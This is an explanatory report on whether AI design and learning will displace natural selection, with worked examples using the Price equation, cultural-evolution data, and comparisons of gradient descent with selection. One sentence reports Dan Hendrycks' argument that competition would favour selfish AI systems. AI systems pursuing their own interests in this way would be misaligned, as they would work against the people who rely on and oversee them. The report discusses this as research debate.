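# Whether advanced AI would end evolution as the main driver of change, and what would replace selection

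## What selection is, and what its end would mean

Natural selection changes a population over generations because organisms that survive and reproduce better than others pass on their characteristics. It produced eyes, wings and brains without a plan. Human culture later added a faster kind of change, in which people learn from one another and alter what they learn. AI systems have now begun to write and test changes to their own code. Some writers conclude that learning and deliberate design will soon replace selection as the main driver of change. Others expect selection to reappear among AI systems. The disagreement is partly about facts and partly due to the phrase "the end of evolution", which people use for several different claims.

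### The conditions for selection

In *The Units of Selection*, the geneticist Richard Lewontin (1970) reduced Darwin's argument to three principles. Individuals in a population differ in form, physiology or behaviour (variation). Individuals with different characteristics survive and reproduce at different rates (differential reproduction). Offspring resemble their parents in how much they contribute to later generations (heredity). While all three hold, the population will evolve. Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, calls this perhaps the most commonly cited summary of evolution by natural selection.

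Lewontin's principles do not mention genes. Any correlation between parent and offspring counts as inheritance, and Lewontin named cultural inheritance as well as genetic inheritance. The principles also do not require competition for scarce resources. Two strains of bacteria growing in more broth than they can use still undergo selection if one strain divides faster. In his view, any entities that vary, reproduce and inherit may evolve, from molecules before the origin of life to whole ecosystems.

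The simplest case he described involved molecules rather than organisms. Sol Spiegelman and his colleagues put RNA in a test tube with an enzyme that copies it. Occasional copying errors produced mutants, and some of them spread. With a chemical that slowed copying, ordinary RNA took 4.1 minutes to double and a resistant mutant took 2.0. Without the chemical, both doubled every minute, so the mutant had an advantage only when the chemical was present.

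Ideas, firms and programs can meet the same conditions. Go players copy the opening moves of successful players, and those openings become common. A shop with a better routine opens more branches, and each branch uses the same routine. Programs vary, and people copy and adapt the ones that work. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) describes the Darwin Gödel Machine, in which AI agents rewrite parts of their own program and test each new version. The versions that do well become the starting point for the next round.

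Selection can also act at several levels at once, and in opposite directions. In Lewontin's example, a mutant particle inside the cells of the mould *Aspergillus* suppresses the normal particle and multiplies in its place, but a mould that carries only the mutant particle dies. Anyone who claims that selection will end therefore has to say whether they mean selection among genes, people, firms, copies of a program, or the companies that make the programs.

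### Fitness, cultural evolution and optimisation

Fitness is the number of copies or descendants that a variant leaves, relative to others in the same population. Even a bad song has high cultural fitness if many people learn it. In *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, Harris (2026) takes the fitness of an AI program to be the amount of computing resources that humans allocate to its descendants, so people could in principle set it.

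Cultural evolution is change over time in the traits that people pass on by imitation, language or teaching, such as tools, beliefs and customs. *Cultural selection and biased transformation* (Mesoudi, 2020) separates two processes within it. In cultural selection, people prefer to copy some individuals or variants over others, as when apprentices copy the most successful craftsman. In biased transformation, people change what they have learned in a consistent direction before anyone learns it from them. One form of this is guided variation, where someone improves a technique by trial and error or by reasoning, and others learn the improved version without being selective about whom they copy.

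The wider term "optimisation process" covers anything that reaches rare states, scoring high on some measure, far sooner than random guessing would, whether or not anything reproduces. Arthur (2026), in *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection*, illustrates the difference with an example adapted from Richard Dawkins: a lock with 23 wheels, 26 letters on each wheel, and one target phrase. At one random guess a second, the expected wait is about 10^25 years. If each correct letter stays in place while the other wheels keep spinning, the wait falls to about ten minutes when the letters have to come right in a fixed order, and to about a minute and a half, by Arthur's approximate formula, when they can come right in any order. A billion people guessing at random in parallel would still need about 10^16 years.

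Arthur's lock never reproduces. It is a single object that changes and keeps its improvements, so it meets his broader conditions for "cumulative selection" but not Lewontin's. This report uses "selection" in the narrower sense of a change in a population that happens because some variants leave more copies than others and the copies resemble their source. Natural selection is therefore one of several optimisation processes, and a student correcting mistakes or an engineer revising a drawing is using a different one.

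### The Price equation

To ask how much of a change comes from selection, one needs a way of separating it from the rest. George Price supplied one in *Selection and Covariance* (1970). In the notation of Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, slightly simplified, it reads:

change in average z = Cov(w, z) + E(w × Δz)

Here z is the value of a trait in each member of the earlier population, and w is that member's fitness, scaled so that the average is 1. Δz is the difference in that trait between a member and its descendants. Cov is covariance, which is positive when members with more of the trait leave more descendants, and E is the average over the earlier population. The change in a population's average trait equals a selection term, which arises because some members leave more descendants than others, plus a transmission term, which arises because descendants differ from their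 source.

Suppose that two designs of a program have equal shares of a population, with 100 running programs each. A program of the first design leaves one copy and a program of the second leaves three. Only the second design has a certain trait, so z is 0 for the first and 1 for the second, and the trait's share starts at 0.50. The average number of copies is two, which makes the relative fitnesses 0.5 and 1.5. The covariance is the average of w × z minus the product of the two separate averages:

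(0.5 × 0 + 1.5 × 1)/2 − 1 × 0.5 = 0.25

If copying is faithful, the transmission term is zero and the trait's share rises from 0.50 to 0.75, or 300 of the 400 copies. If a fifth of the second design's copies lose the trait, the selection term stays at 0.25, but Δz is −0.2 for the second design, so the transmission term is (0.5 × 0 + 1.5 × −0.2)/2 = −0.15. The trait's share then ends at 0.60, or 240 of the 400 copies.

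The loss in this example could be an accident, but the arithmetic is the same for deliberate change. If engineers added the trait to every copy of the first design, and the second design's copies all kept it, the transmission term would be +0.25 and the trait would reach every program in one step. If both designs had left equal numbers of copies, the selection term would have been zero, and the engineers' change alone would have brought the trait to every program. Design, learning and copying errors all enter through the transmission term.

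The equation is an identity, true by definition, and as Gardner stresses, it does not predict what a population will do next. Mesoudi notes that a changing environment can also alter the second term, so that term does not always measure transformation by learners or designers. *The Price equation and the causal analysis of evolutionary change* argues that neither term has a causal meaning without added assumptions about what causes what. The equation is still a good bookkeeping device because it exposes the easy mistake of seeing a population move steadily towards some useful form and inferring that selection moved it.

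Nettle (2020), in *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture*, demonstrated the mistake with simulated singers. Each population had 1,000 singers over 20 generations, and every learner took five singers of the previous generation as teachers. The trait was how unpredictable a song was, and simpler songs were easier to learn and sing. In the first run, singers of simple songs attracted more learners, who copied them faithfully. In the second, learners chose teachers at random but forgot details and filled the gaps with something more obvious. In the third, singers of complicated songs had prestige and attracted more learners, who again simplified what they heard. Songs became simpler in all three runs, and the curves look almost the same, but selection caused the change only in the first. The second run had no selection, and in the third, the learners' simplifying outweighed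 selection for complicated songs.

According to Nettle, biologists seldom need to worry about this because DNA is copied faithfully and mutation is random with respect to what would be useful. The average transmission term in genetics is therefore usually close to zero, and steady improvement in an organism has to come from selection. People, by contrast, alter what they pass on, often for a purpose.

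### Three claims about the end of evolution

The mildest claim is that selection continues, but other kinds of change become so much faster that it contributes little over any period of interest. In the equation, the transmission term is then much larger than the selection term for the traits people care about, when both are measured over the same period. Someone can make this claim about human genes today and still accept that they are under selection.

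A different claim is that selection would no longer be the source of new adaptations, meaning features that serve a function and that random guessing would almost never find. In Darwin's account, variation is undirected, and organisms come to fit their surroundings because selection retains the rare variants that work. If designers produce variants that already work, selection may still sort them, as a market sorts finished products, but the useful structure existed before the sorting. Experiments in which people pass a story or an invented language along a chain show that such structure can arise without any sorting. Each participant teaches exactly one other, so all have equal fitness, yet Nettle reports that features such as regular grammar still emerge. Selection did build the brains that regularised the language, so it is part of the history of every design, but that does not make it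 the process producing new designs now.

The strongest claim is that selection stops determining what persists. This would require that differences between variants no longer affect what the future contains, or that something reliably cancels their effect. This could happen if nothing is copied any more, if all variants are alike in the respects that matter, if every variant is copied the same number of times, or if some authority keeps correcting the results.

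Selection can be slow and still determine what persists. Suppose two families of AI systems have equal shares of the market, and designers extensively redesign both every month. One family leaves 1 per cent more copies a month than the other because of a feature that its designers never change. After one month, its share has risen from 50 to about 50.2 per cent, and an observer would rightly attribute nearly all the visible change to design. After 1,000 months, or about 83 years, its share is above 99.99 per cent. Everything else about the systems may have changed many times by then, but selection has made the unchanged feature almost universal.

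This result holds only if nobody removes the feature. If designers removed it from just 1 per cent of the copies each month, they would cancel the advantage (1.01 × 0.99 is slightly less than 1) and the feature would slowly decline. Weak selection prevails only where designers are indifferent to a feature or change it in different directions. Studies of culture have found both outcomes. In Nettle's third run, transformation beat selection, whereas Mesoudi cites a model in which selection determined the long-run result despite strong transformation. These findings can be reconciled, because learners who all alter a trait in the same direction can overwhelm selection, but when they settle on several different versions, selection can still favour some over others. For AI, the outcome therefore depends largely on whether designers would agree on what to correct and could keep correcting it everywhere.

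Even if reproduction stopped, selection might continue, depending on how it is defined. Mann (2025), in *The Price Equation Since Price*, works through Price's example of a shopper picking good apples from a grocer's stock. The apples in the basket are better on average than those in the shop, which is selection under the Price equation even though no apple has had offspring. It would not meet Lewontin's conditions. Similarly, weather dissolves the softer minerals in granite and leaves quartz sand. Arthur calls such a process a sieve and distinguishes it from cumulative selection because it only filters existing variation and generates none. So a world in which nothing was copied could still fill up with whatever lasts longest, even if no new adaptation ever arose.

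The question also stops making sense when no one can tell who descended from whom, because measuring fitness requires counting descendants. Nettle describes two colleagues who revise a theory back and forth until neither person's view is the ancestor of the other's. A program assembled from pieces of a thousand others poses the same difficulty. Theories and programs like these may change very quickly, but no one could measure their fitness.

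### The main positions

The computer scientist Richard Sutton holds that an age of replication is giving way to an age of design. Lo and Zhao expect AI agents to take over part of the search for their own improvements, which they call agent-directed evolution. They credit a 1991 essay by Farmer and Belin with anticipating that design would replace random variation as the source of innovation in artificial organisms. Harris treats design and selection as working together, with AI systems proposing their successors and humans deciding which of them get computing power. Dan Hendrycks, a researcher in AI safety, argues that competition would bring selection back and favour selfish AI systems. In *Evolvable AI*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry argue that the outcome depends on whether copying is controlled by humans, which they call a breeder setting, or by an open environment, which they call an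 ecosystem setting. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has described futures in which long competition removes much of what people value, unless a single power at the highest level prevents it.

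## How far culture has already overtaken genes

The mildest claim about the end of evolution is that selection continues but other kinds of change now far outpace it. Humans offer a test of this claim that doesn't involve AI. Biologists can estimate how fast selection changes human genes, and archaeologists have measured how fast tools and houses change. Culture changes faster than human bodies evolve, but the measured gap is smaller than some well-known statements suggest, and selection on human genes has not stopped.

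### The pace of genetic change

Animal breeders predict the effect of one generation of selection with a short formula, the breeder's equation:

response = heritability × selection differential

The selection differential is a trait's average among parents, weighted by their number of offspring, minus its average in the whole population. Multiplying it by heritability, the share of the trait's variation that comes from the additive effects of genes, gives the change in one generation. If parents are on average 0.02 standard deviations taller than the population and heritability is 0.4, their children's generation will be 0.008 standard deviations taller than the last one. At that rate, a change of one standard deviation (about seven centimetres for men's height) takes 125 generations, or 3,500 years if a generation lasts 28 years.

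Genetic change can be faster than this. A breeder who uses only parents that average one standard deviation above the rest gets the same change in two and a half generations. Human genes change slowly because selection on most traits is weak and generations are long.

In *Cultural inheritance is driving a major transition in human evolution*, Waring and Wood compare genes with culture by dividing the response to selection by the length of a generation. A cultural generation is the average time between learning something and passing it on, which can be seconds. If people passed on a skill after a year, the same heritability and selection differential would produce one standard deviation of change in 125 years. Heritability and the differential can also be higher for culture, because teachers correct mistakes and learners seek out the best performers. But learners who average many teachers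 weaken the differential, and people make far more copying errors than cells do. The formula also leaves out any improvements learners make before passing the skill on.

### Measured rates of change

*The Pace of Cultural Evolution* (Perreault 2012) compared 573 rates of change in artefacts with 503 rates of change in animal bodies. The artefact rates came from the archaeological and historical record, mostly in North America, and were for simple dimensions such as the width of arrowheads, the thickness of pots and the depth of houses. The animal rates came from living and fossil populations, excluding laboratory animals and populations that people had disturbed. Perreault expressed both in darwins, the change in a measurement's natural logarithm divided by the time elapsed in millions of years. Because the unit uses logarithms, a 10 per cent change counts equally in an arrowhead and a longhouse.

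Comparing average rates directly would be misleading, because measured rates fall as the interval between measurements grows. If a bird population's beaks lengthen in a dry year and shorten again in a wet one, someone who measures every year records two fast changes, while someone who measures only at the start and end records none. Perreault found the same pattern in artefacts, so he fitted a line relating rate to interval for each group and compared the lines at equal intervals.

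Over a month, animal traits and artefacts both typically change by about 1 per cent. Over a year, an animal trait changes by about 1.5 per cent and an artefact by 2.2 per cent. Over 1,000 years, the animal trait changes by 6 per cent and the artefact by 42 per cent, a rate nearly six times as high. Many of these animals breed much faster than people do, so Perreault also calculated change per generation, counting a human generation as 20 years and leaving out fossils. On that measure, culture changed faster over every interval.

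In *Our Biotech Future* (2007), the physicist Freeman Dyson put cultural evolution at a thousand times the speed of Darwinian evolution. He returned to the figure in *Biological and Cultural Evolution* (2019), comparing the 200,000 years of our species' biological history with the 200 years in which farmers became city-dwellers. This compares different changes over very different intervals, which Perreault's method is designed to avoid. A thousandfold gap may well exist for some technologies, but the data on pots and arrowheads do not show one.

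Armand Leroi, an evolutionary biologist at Imperial College London, and his colleagues measured change in hit songs, novels, car models and medical papers. Their song data covered 17,094 entries in the American charts between 1960 and 2010, according to Scientific American. These cultural products changed about as fast as most of the dozen or so animals in the comparison, which included Darwin's finches and peppered moths, according to Inside Science's *Which Evolves Faster, Culture or Biology?* (2020). Perreault objected that those animals have generations of about a year, and that the useful comparison is with a species that breeds as slowly as humans. Leroi agreed that even the slowest of the cultural products he measured change faster than human biology. He also expected computers, for which he had no data, to change very fast compared with organisms.

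Gaps in Perreault's sample probably make cultural change look slower than it is. When artefacts at a site change abruptly, archaeologists often cannot tell whether the inhabitants changed their habits or other people replaced them, so the sample tends to miss the fastest changes. It also omits laws, beliefs and institutions. A more basic limit is that a rate in darwins does not show whether selection caused the change, and neither do the curves from Nettle's simulated singers.

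### Is culture replacing genetic inheritance?

Waring and Wood (2021), in *Long-term gene–culture coevolution and the human evolutionary transition*, propose that culture is gradually replacing genes as the main human system of inheritance, through a process they call cultural pre-emption. People solve a problem with a tool or a practice before selection can change their genes, and the solution removes the advantage that a helpful gene would have had. For example, caesarean sections save women who would otherwise have died in childbirth, which has weakened selection against difficult births. A daughter born by caesarean is slightly more likely to need one herself, and so to depend on hospitals for a safe birth.

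The pair restated the theory in the journal *BioScience* in 2025. Wood says "Cultural evolution eats genetic evolution for breakfast" in the University of Maine's *Culture is driving a major shift in human evolution, new theory proposes*.

Waring and Wood's evidence is mainly a collection of cases, and in some of them culture creates selection on genes. After people began to keep dairy animals, adults who could digest milk had an advantage, and the genes for doing so spread. Their review also attributes much of the growth of the human brain to the benefits of storing cultural knowledge. Culture seems to pre-empt genetic selection most often in medicine, where practices are meant to stop a bodily weakness from killing people. Waring and Wood suggest measuring the transition by culture's share of the variation in human traits that culture and genes together explain, but they give no overall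 figure. They also accept that genes still have an overwhelmingly large role in shaping human traits and that the transition is far from complete.

Culture has largely taken over from genes as the source of new human adaptations, though most of the old ones remain in the genome. When people today face a new disease or a colder climate, they respond with vaccines and heating long before selection could produce a genetic adaptation. But genes still carry the instructions for eyes, hands and brains, and no school or hospital could replace them.

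### Selection on living people

In *The end of selection as a driver of human evolution*, Kiaris (2022) argues that societies increasingly give everyone food, shelter and medicine, whatever their biological abilities. If this continues, he predicts, differences between people will stop affecting how many children they have. Human genes would still change through chance events, mutation and migration, but selection would play a minimal role.

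However, people with equal access to medicine still have different numbers of children. Even when nearly every child survives, people differ in how many children they want, when they start having them and whether they find a partner. If genes influence any of these even slightly, selection continues. Kiaris anticipates this objection and claims that the number of children does not correlate with education or wealth, but studies of two rich countries found that it does correlate with education.

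In *Selection against variants in the genome associated with educational attainment* (2017), Augustine Kong and colleagues studied about 130,000 Icelanders born between 1910 and 1990. They gave each person a polygenic score, which adds up many DNA variants, weighted by how strongly each is associated with years of schooling. People with higher scores had fewer children and had them later, and the average score fell by about 0.01 standard deviations per decade. In *Genetic evidence for natural selection in humans in the contemporary United States* (2016), Jonathan Beauchamp found selection in the same direction among older Americans and estimated that it reduced schooling by about a month and a half per generation.

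Actual schooling rose by years over the twentieth century because governments built schools and employers rewarded qualifications. Selection was therefore measurable but could not be seen in schooling data alone. The genetic scores also partly reflect family background, so their decline is weak evidence about anyone's abilities. It does show that people with different genes are leaving different numbers of descendants, which Kiaris expects to end.

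A further difficulty with his alternative is that random change in gene frequencies is powerful only in small populations. Dyson, who agreed that culture had become the driving force, pointed out in his 2019 essay that this drift is negligible in an established species with millions or billions of members. With eight billion people, even weak selection can outweigh drift for many traits.

Selection also acts through groups with unusual birth rates. The Hutterites, a religious community in North America whose members hold property in common, grew by more than 4 per cent a year, from 443 people in 1880 to 8,542 in 1950, almost entirely through births. Joseph Eaton and Albert Mayer, who studied them in the early 1950s, found that women who had finished having children had about ten on average. This high birth rate need not depend on any special gene, since the Hutterites' religion discouraged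 birth control and the whole colony shared the cost of raising a child. Parents passed on their beliefs along with their genes, so both became more common.

A group that starts at 0.1 per cent of a population and grows 3 per cent a year faster than everyone else becomes half of it in about 230 years, far less than the 3,500 years in the height example. But this requires the group to maintain its birth rate and its children to remain members. Hutterite fertility fell considerably in the later twentieth century, and many other religious groups lose members to the society around them. Extrapolations from high-fertility groups assume that the group's culture will stay the same for centuries, but cultures rarely do.

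### How much of cultural change is selection?

Dyson wrote that cultural evolution "is not Darwinian", because ideas spread between unrelated people. He was right in his sense of "Darwinian", which meant competition between species that do not interbreed. But ideas that spread this way can still undergo selection as Lewontin defined it, since one recipe can be copied more often than another whether or not the cooks are related.

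Some cultural change works through births and deaths. Beheim and Baldini (2012) split the change in a population's average cultural trait into reproductive success, transmission from parents to offspring, death, immigration, emigration and change within individuals. Religion in the United States shows why the split is useful. Conservative Protestant denominations grew during the twentieth century while the older mainline ones shrank. *The Demographic Imperative in Religious Change in the United States* (Hout, Greeley and Wilde, 2001) attributed about three-quarters of the shift to women in conservative denominations having more children and having them earlier, although many observers had assumed that people were switching denominations.

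More often, people change culture by choosing what to copy (cultural selection, also called biased copying) or by improving what they have learned (guided variation). Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson pointed out in *Culture and the Evolutionary Process* (1985) that only biased copying needs variety. If every baker uses the same recipe, an apprentice gains nothing by choosing which baker to copy, but a baker working alone can still improve the recipe.

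*Foresight in Cultural Evolution* (Mesoudi, 2008) answers a common criticism of Darwinian accounts of culture, that human foresight sets culture apart from evolution. Darwin's argument requires variation but not blind variation, so variants that people design can still undergo selection. Mesoudi also warns against confusing foresight with clairvoyance, since inventors predict from past experience and are often wrong, which leaves others to sort the good ideas from the bad. Foresight and selection can therefore operate together, but this does not settle how much of an improvement comes from the inventor's reasoning and how much from the sorting afterwards.

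Nicolas Claidière, Thom Scott-Phillips and Dan Sperber were more sceptical in *How Darwinian is cultural evolution?* (2014). They treat selection as a special case of a wider process called attraction, in which people reconstruct what they have seen or heard and their versions tend to drift towards certain forms. To tell the two apart, they ask which earlier items gave rise to which later ones. Under pure selection, elaborate drawings lead only to elaborate drawings and plain ones to plain ones, and a type spreads by leaving more copies. An elaborate drawing can also lead to a plain one under attraction, or the reverse.

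Suppose that every drawing inspires exactly one new drawing. Thirty per cent of those based on an elaborate original come out plain, and 10 per cent of those based on a plain original come out elaborate. The population will settle at one-quarter elaborate and three-quarters plain from any starting point. This happens without selection, because no drawing leaves more copies than another. A good deal of the change in language, stories and folk beliefs probably happens this way. Selection should matter more where people copy closely and can see results, as with a proven boat design or a profitable business method.

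### Has selection among cultures weakened?

The economist Robin Hanson accepts that culture has overtaken genes and worries about what now controls culture. In *Beware Cultural Drift* (2024) and related essays, he distinguishes practices that vary within a society from norms that nearly everyone in it shares. Firms can try different software, and bad choices cost them money. A society's attitudes to marriage, work or authority are harder to test, because they have to be compared with those of other societies. For most of history there were thousands of fairly separate peasant cultures, and famine, war and disease destroyed many of those whose norms served them badly. Trade, travel and mass media have since merged them into a few large cultures, while wealth and peace protect the ones that remain. Norms are also changing faster than before. Hanson concludes that they can now move in harmful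 directions for a long time without correction, and his main example is birth rates too low to replace the population.

The main reply is that people can correct norms without waiting for a society to collapse. They notice problems, argue about them and borrow from countries that do better, which is guided variation and biased copying at the level of institutions. Many countries adopted sewers, vaccination and central banks this way. Such correction works best where results appear quickly and people agree on what counts as success. It works less well for norms whose effects take generations to appear, and worse still when people judge those norms by values they learned from the same culture. Low fertility fits that description fairly well, since many governments have tried to raise birth rates and few have had much lasting success.

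Hanson's argument also implies that selection will return. Insular groups with many children would eventually outnumber everyone else, and their norms would spread with them. The Hutterites' falling birth rate is a reason to doubt that any particular group will keep growing this way, but a new group could take its place.

### AI as a producer and filter of culture

Levin Brinkmann and colleagues (2023) use the term "machine culture", also the title of their paper, for culture that machines generate or mediate. They argue that machines are already changing cultural variation, transmission and selection. Image generators and game-playing programs produce new variants. Chatbots pass on knowledge that people once learned from parents, teachers or books. Recommendation algorithms influence which songs, videos and news stories people see, and therefore which ones they can copy.

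Go provides some of the best evidence that people adopt what machines invent. In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, Minkyu Shin and colleagues (2023) examined 5.8 million moves by professional players between 1950 and 2021. The quality of play had changed little for decades, but it rose after AI programs began to beat the best humans in 2016. Players also tried more moves that nobody had made before in the same position. They had learned from programs that found strong moves humans had overlooked.

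AI has similarly influenced spoken language, without obviously improving it. In *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication*, Hiromu Yakura and colleagues (2024) analysed recordings of academic talks and podcasts and found that, after ChatGPT's release, speakers used words the chatbot favours, such as "delve", more often than earlier trends would predict. Some speakers may have been reading from scripts written with a chatbot's help, but the words also appeared in spontaneous conversation.

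In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content* (2024), Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser had about 300 people write very short stories, some with access to ideas from a language model. Readers rated the stories written with AI ideas as more creative on average, but those stories were also more alike. If many writers take suggestions from the same few models, readers will have less variety to choose from, and selection among stories will have less effect. The models' developers would then have more influence over what people write, because a change to one model would reach all of its users at once.

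## Does gradient descent differ in kind from natural selection?

Chatbots and Go programs owe most of their abilities to gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts a model's parameters in the direction that most reduces a measured error. Some writers see this as fast natural selection, and others as a different process. Which view is right affects how much we can infer about AI from the history of life. It also determines where AI training belongs in the Price equation, and so whether its growing role counts as continued selection or as something else replacing it.

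### One step of each process

A neural network is a long calculation whose result depends on its parameters, and large language models have billions of them. In training, a program runs the network on some examples and computes a loss, a number that is higher when the network's answers are worse. It then works back through the calculation with the chain rule of calculus, a procedure called backpropagation, to find how the loss would respond to a small increase in each parameter. Together these slopes form the gradient, ∇L. The update is

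new parameters = old parameters − η × ∇L

where η, the learning rate, is a small positive number.

A simple network might multiply each of two inputs by its own parameter and add the results. If both parameters are 1, the inputs are 3 and 1, and the right answer is 7, the network outputs 4 and the squared error is 9. The slope of the squared error is −18 for the first parameter and −6 for the second. With a learning rate of 0.01, gradient descent changes the parameters to 1.18 and 1.06, which raises the output to 4.60 and reduces the squared error to 5.76. The first parameter gets three times the correction because its input is three times as large. The process involves a single network, whose new parameters overwrite the old ones.

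Natural selection works on variants that mutation and the reshuffling of genes have already produced, and nobody calculates a score. For traits that many genes influence, such as body size, the geneticist Russell Lande gave an equation in 1979 for the change over one generation:

change in average traits = G × β

The selection gradient, β, lists the slope of relative fitness against each trait, with the other traits held constant. G is a table of genetic variances and covariances, which measure how much heritable variation each trait has and how much the traits vary together. With a single trait, the equation is another form of the breeder's equation.

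Suppose longer bills help a finch survive and deeper bills make no difference, so β is 0.1 for length and 0 for depth. If the genetic variance in length is 0.5 and its covariance with depth is 0.3, average length rises by 0.05 and average depth by 0.03. Depth increases only because some genes influence both traits.

Gradient descent and natural selection both multiply a slope by a factor that sets the size of the response. An engineer chooses that factor in gradient descent, while in a population it depends on the heritable variation available. A trait with no heritable variation will not respond to selection, however strong.

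### When selection follows the gradient

Both updates can be derived from the selection term of the Price equation, Cov(w, z), as Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, demonstrates. Draw the best straight line through a plot of fitness against a trait, and the covariance equals the slope of the line times the variance of the trait. With several traits, the variance becomes a matrix and the result has the form of Lande's equation. Frank's general version is

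change = M × f + b + noise

where f is usually the slope of performance and M rescales the response in each direction. The extra term b covers influences such as momentum, which keeps some training algorithms moving the way they were already going. Newton's method, Bayesian updating and the widely used training algorithm Adam all fit this template, with different choices of M and b.

Frank describes the law as notation rather than an empirical hypothesis, so the shared form does not show that the processes work alike. In his derivation, M for natural selection is the population's covariance matrix, which shrinks as the members become more alike. Once they are identical, the selection term is zero. Gradient descent can still change a single model, which has no variation, because its M is a learning rate that someone chose.

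Random mutation and selection can also produce a gradient step. Oly Sourbut worked out conditions under which natural selection and gradient descent are equivalent, and the essay *genes did misalignment first* uses his result to compare them. In the simplest case, a parent has two offspring, each with a tiny random mutation that is equally likely to go in any direction, and the fitter one is more likely to become the next parent. Because the mutations are tiny, the change in fitness depends only on how far each one goes along the gradient. Selection therefore favors no sideways direction, so sideways movements cancel on average and the average step points along the gradient.

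*Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent* (Whitelam, Selin and colleagues, 2020) analyses a procedure that mutates a single network. The procedure adds a random number with variance σ² to each parameter and keeps the mutated network if its loss is no higher. If the loss has risen by ΔU, the procedure keeps the mutation with probability e^(−βΔU), so a larger β (unrelated to Lande's) makes this less likely. For small mutations, this amounts to gradient descent with a learning rate of βσ²/2, plus random noise. If the procedure rejects every mutation that raises the loss, the network still moves along the gradient on average, but the size of the step no longer depends on how steep the gradient is. Simulations with shallow and deep networks showed that the correspondence can also hold for mutations of finite size.

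These statements hold on average, but a single run looks very different. Under the strict rule, each attempted mutation moves the network an average of about 0.4σ along the gradient. In a network with a million parameters, the random movement is about 700σ.

Natural populations also violate most of the conditions. Sourbut's derivation requires a fixed fitness function, but an organism's fitness depends on predators, rivals and mates that are themselves evolving. It also requires traits that vary continuously, but DNA consists of separate letters, and a bacterium that acquires a whole resistance gene from a neighbour makes a jump rather than a small step along a gradient. The simplest version doesn't allow genes to mix between individuals. A later version does, provided that genes eventually mix throughout the population, which rules out one species splitting into two. Some AI training also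 violates the first condition, since a program that learns Go by playing against itself faces a stronger opponent after each improvement.

The replicator equation, a standard model of evolution, describes a population of many competing types, in which a type's share grows in proportion to its fitness advantage over the average. *Conjugate Natural Selection* (Raab, de Alfaro and Liu, 2022) proves that the best approximation to this equation is natural gradient descent, a version of gradient descent that measures steps by how much they change a probability distribution. Most AI systems are trained with a related method, so the result does not link selection directly to the way they are trained.

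### The case for a difference in kind

Gradient descent requires someone to write down a loss function, whereas natural selection has no target. This is a difference between engineering and nature, but it does not separate gradient descent from selection in general, since pigeon breeders also select with a goal in mind.

A better candidate is how each process assigns credit. Selection acts on whole organisms, so a mutation that improves eyesight may disappear because its carrier also has a weak heart. Sexual reproduction helps by putting the same mutation into many different bodies. In a simplified model in *Information Theory, Inference, and Learning Algorithms* (2003), David MacKay showed that an asexual population gains about one bit of information per generation, while a sexual one can gain roughly as many bits as the square root of the number of sites in its genome, or 10,000 bits for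 100 million sites. Backpropagation calculates a separate slope for each parameter from a single run on the same examples. The backward calculation takes about twice as much computing as the forward one, however many parameters there are.

Gradient descent also doesn't need a population or any deaths. The procedure used by Whitelam and colleagues has no standing population either, but it must make a mutant at each step and then discard either the mutant or the original. Gradient descent updates a model without making a competing version. If engineers apply the same update to 1,000 copies of a model, the whole change falls in the transmission term of the Price equation.

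Natural selection also shapes minds indirectly. It changes a genome, the genome guides the growth of a brain, and the brain then learns. In *A critique of pure learning* (2019), the neuroscientist Anthony Zador called the genome's limited capacity the genomic bottleneck. The human genome has about three billion letters, or six billion bits. A human brain has around 100 trillion connections among 86 billion neurons. Identifying one neuron takes about 36 bits, so a complete list of connections would need some 600,000 times as much space as the genome has. Genes therefore have to supply general rules for growing a brain, and experience fills in much of the rest. What an animal learns dies with it unless others have learned it too. Training, by contrast, directly changes the parameters that produce a model's behaviour, and every copy of the model keeps the changes.

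### What a random direction costs

People often add an argument about efficiency, based on the geometry of high-dimensional spaces. The squared components of a vector of length 1 in d dimensions add up to 1, so if the vector points in a random direction, each averages 1/d. Since the gradient can serve as one of the axes, the squared cosine of the angle between a random direction and the gradient also averages 1/d, which is one in a million for a model with a million parameters.

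In a network with a million parameters, the cosine of the angle between a random line and the gradient is typically about one in a thousand. A step along that line, taken in the better of its two directions, reduces the loss by about a thousandth as much as an equally long step along the gradient. If the loss curves equally in every direction, like a round bowl, the best step along the random line is also about a thousand times shorter than the best gradient step, so the gain falls to a millionth. A random search would therefore need about a million trials to match one gradient step, which takes about as much computation as three runs of the network. With seven billion parameters, the search would need about seven billion trials.

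### Evolution strategies in language models

Evolution strategies are a good test of this argument because they use only random perturbations and scores. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) used them to fine-tune language models, which means training them further after they have learned from a large body of text. In each round, the method makes 30 copies of a model, adds different random noise to all the parameters of each, and scores the copies on a task. It then shifts the original model's parameters by a weighted average of the 30 noise patterns, with positive weights for copies that scored above average and negative weights for those that scored below. Earlier work had used 10,000 or more copies per round for models with at most a few million parameters.

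The main task was Countdown, in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. For example, it can make 950 from 100, 50, 6 and 3 as 100 × (6 + 3) + 50. Qiu and colleagues compared evolution strategies with PPO and GRPO, two forms of reinforcement learning in which a model tries out answers and gradient descent makes the rewarded ones more likely. All the methods evaluated the same number of training examples. Some of the results, in per cent of problems solved, were:

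| Model | Before fine-tuning | Best reinforcement learning result | Evolution strategies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 0.1 | 0.5 | 14.4 |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | 31.2 | 55.1 | 66.8 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 0.4 | 14.5 | 16.8 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 8.1 | 51.3 | 61.2 |

Reinforcement learning is a weak baseline for this comparison because PPO and GRPO also have to estimate their gradients from random trials, since a score for a finished answer does not show which words made it right. When the training data contain the right next word, as in learning from text, backpropagation has far more information to use. Even so, if the argument about the amount of computation required were sound, 30 random directions among seven billion parameters should have achieved almost nothing.

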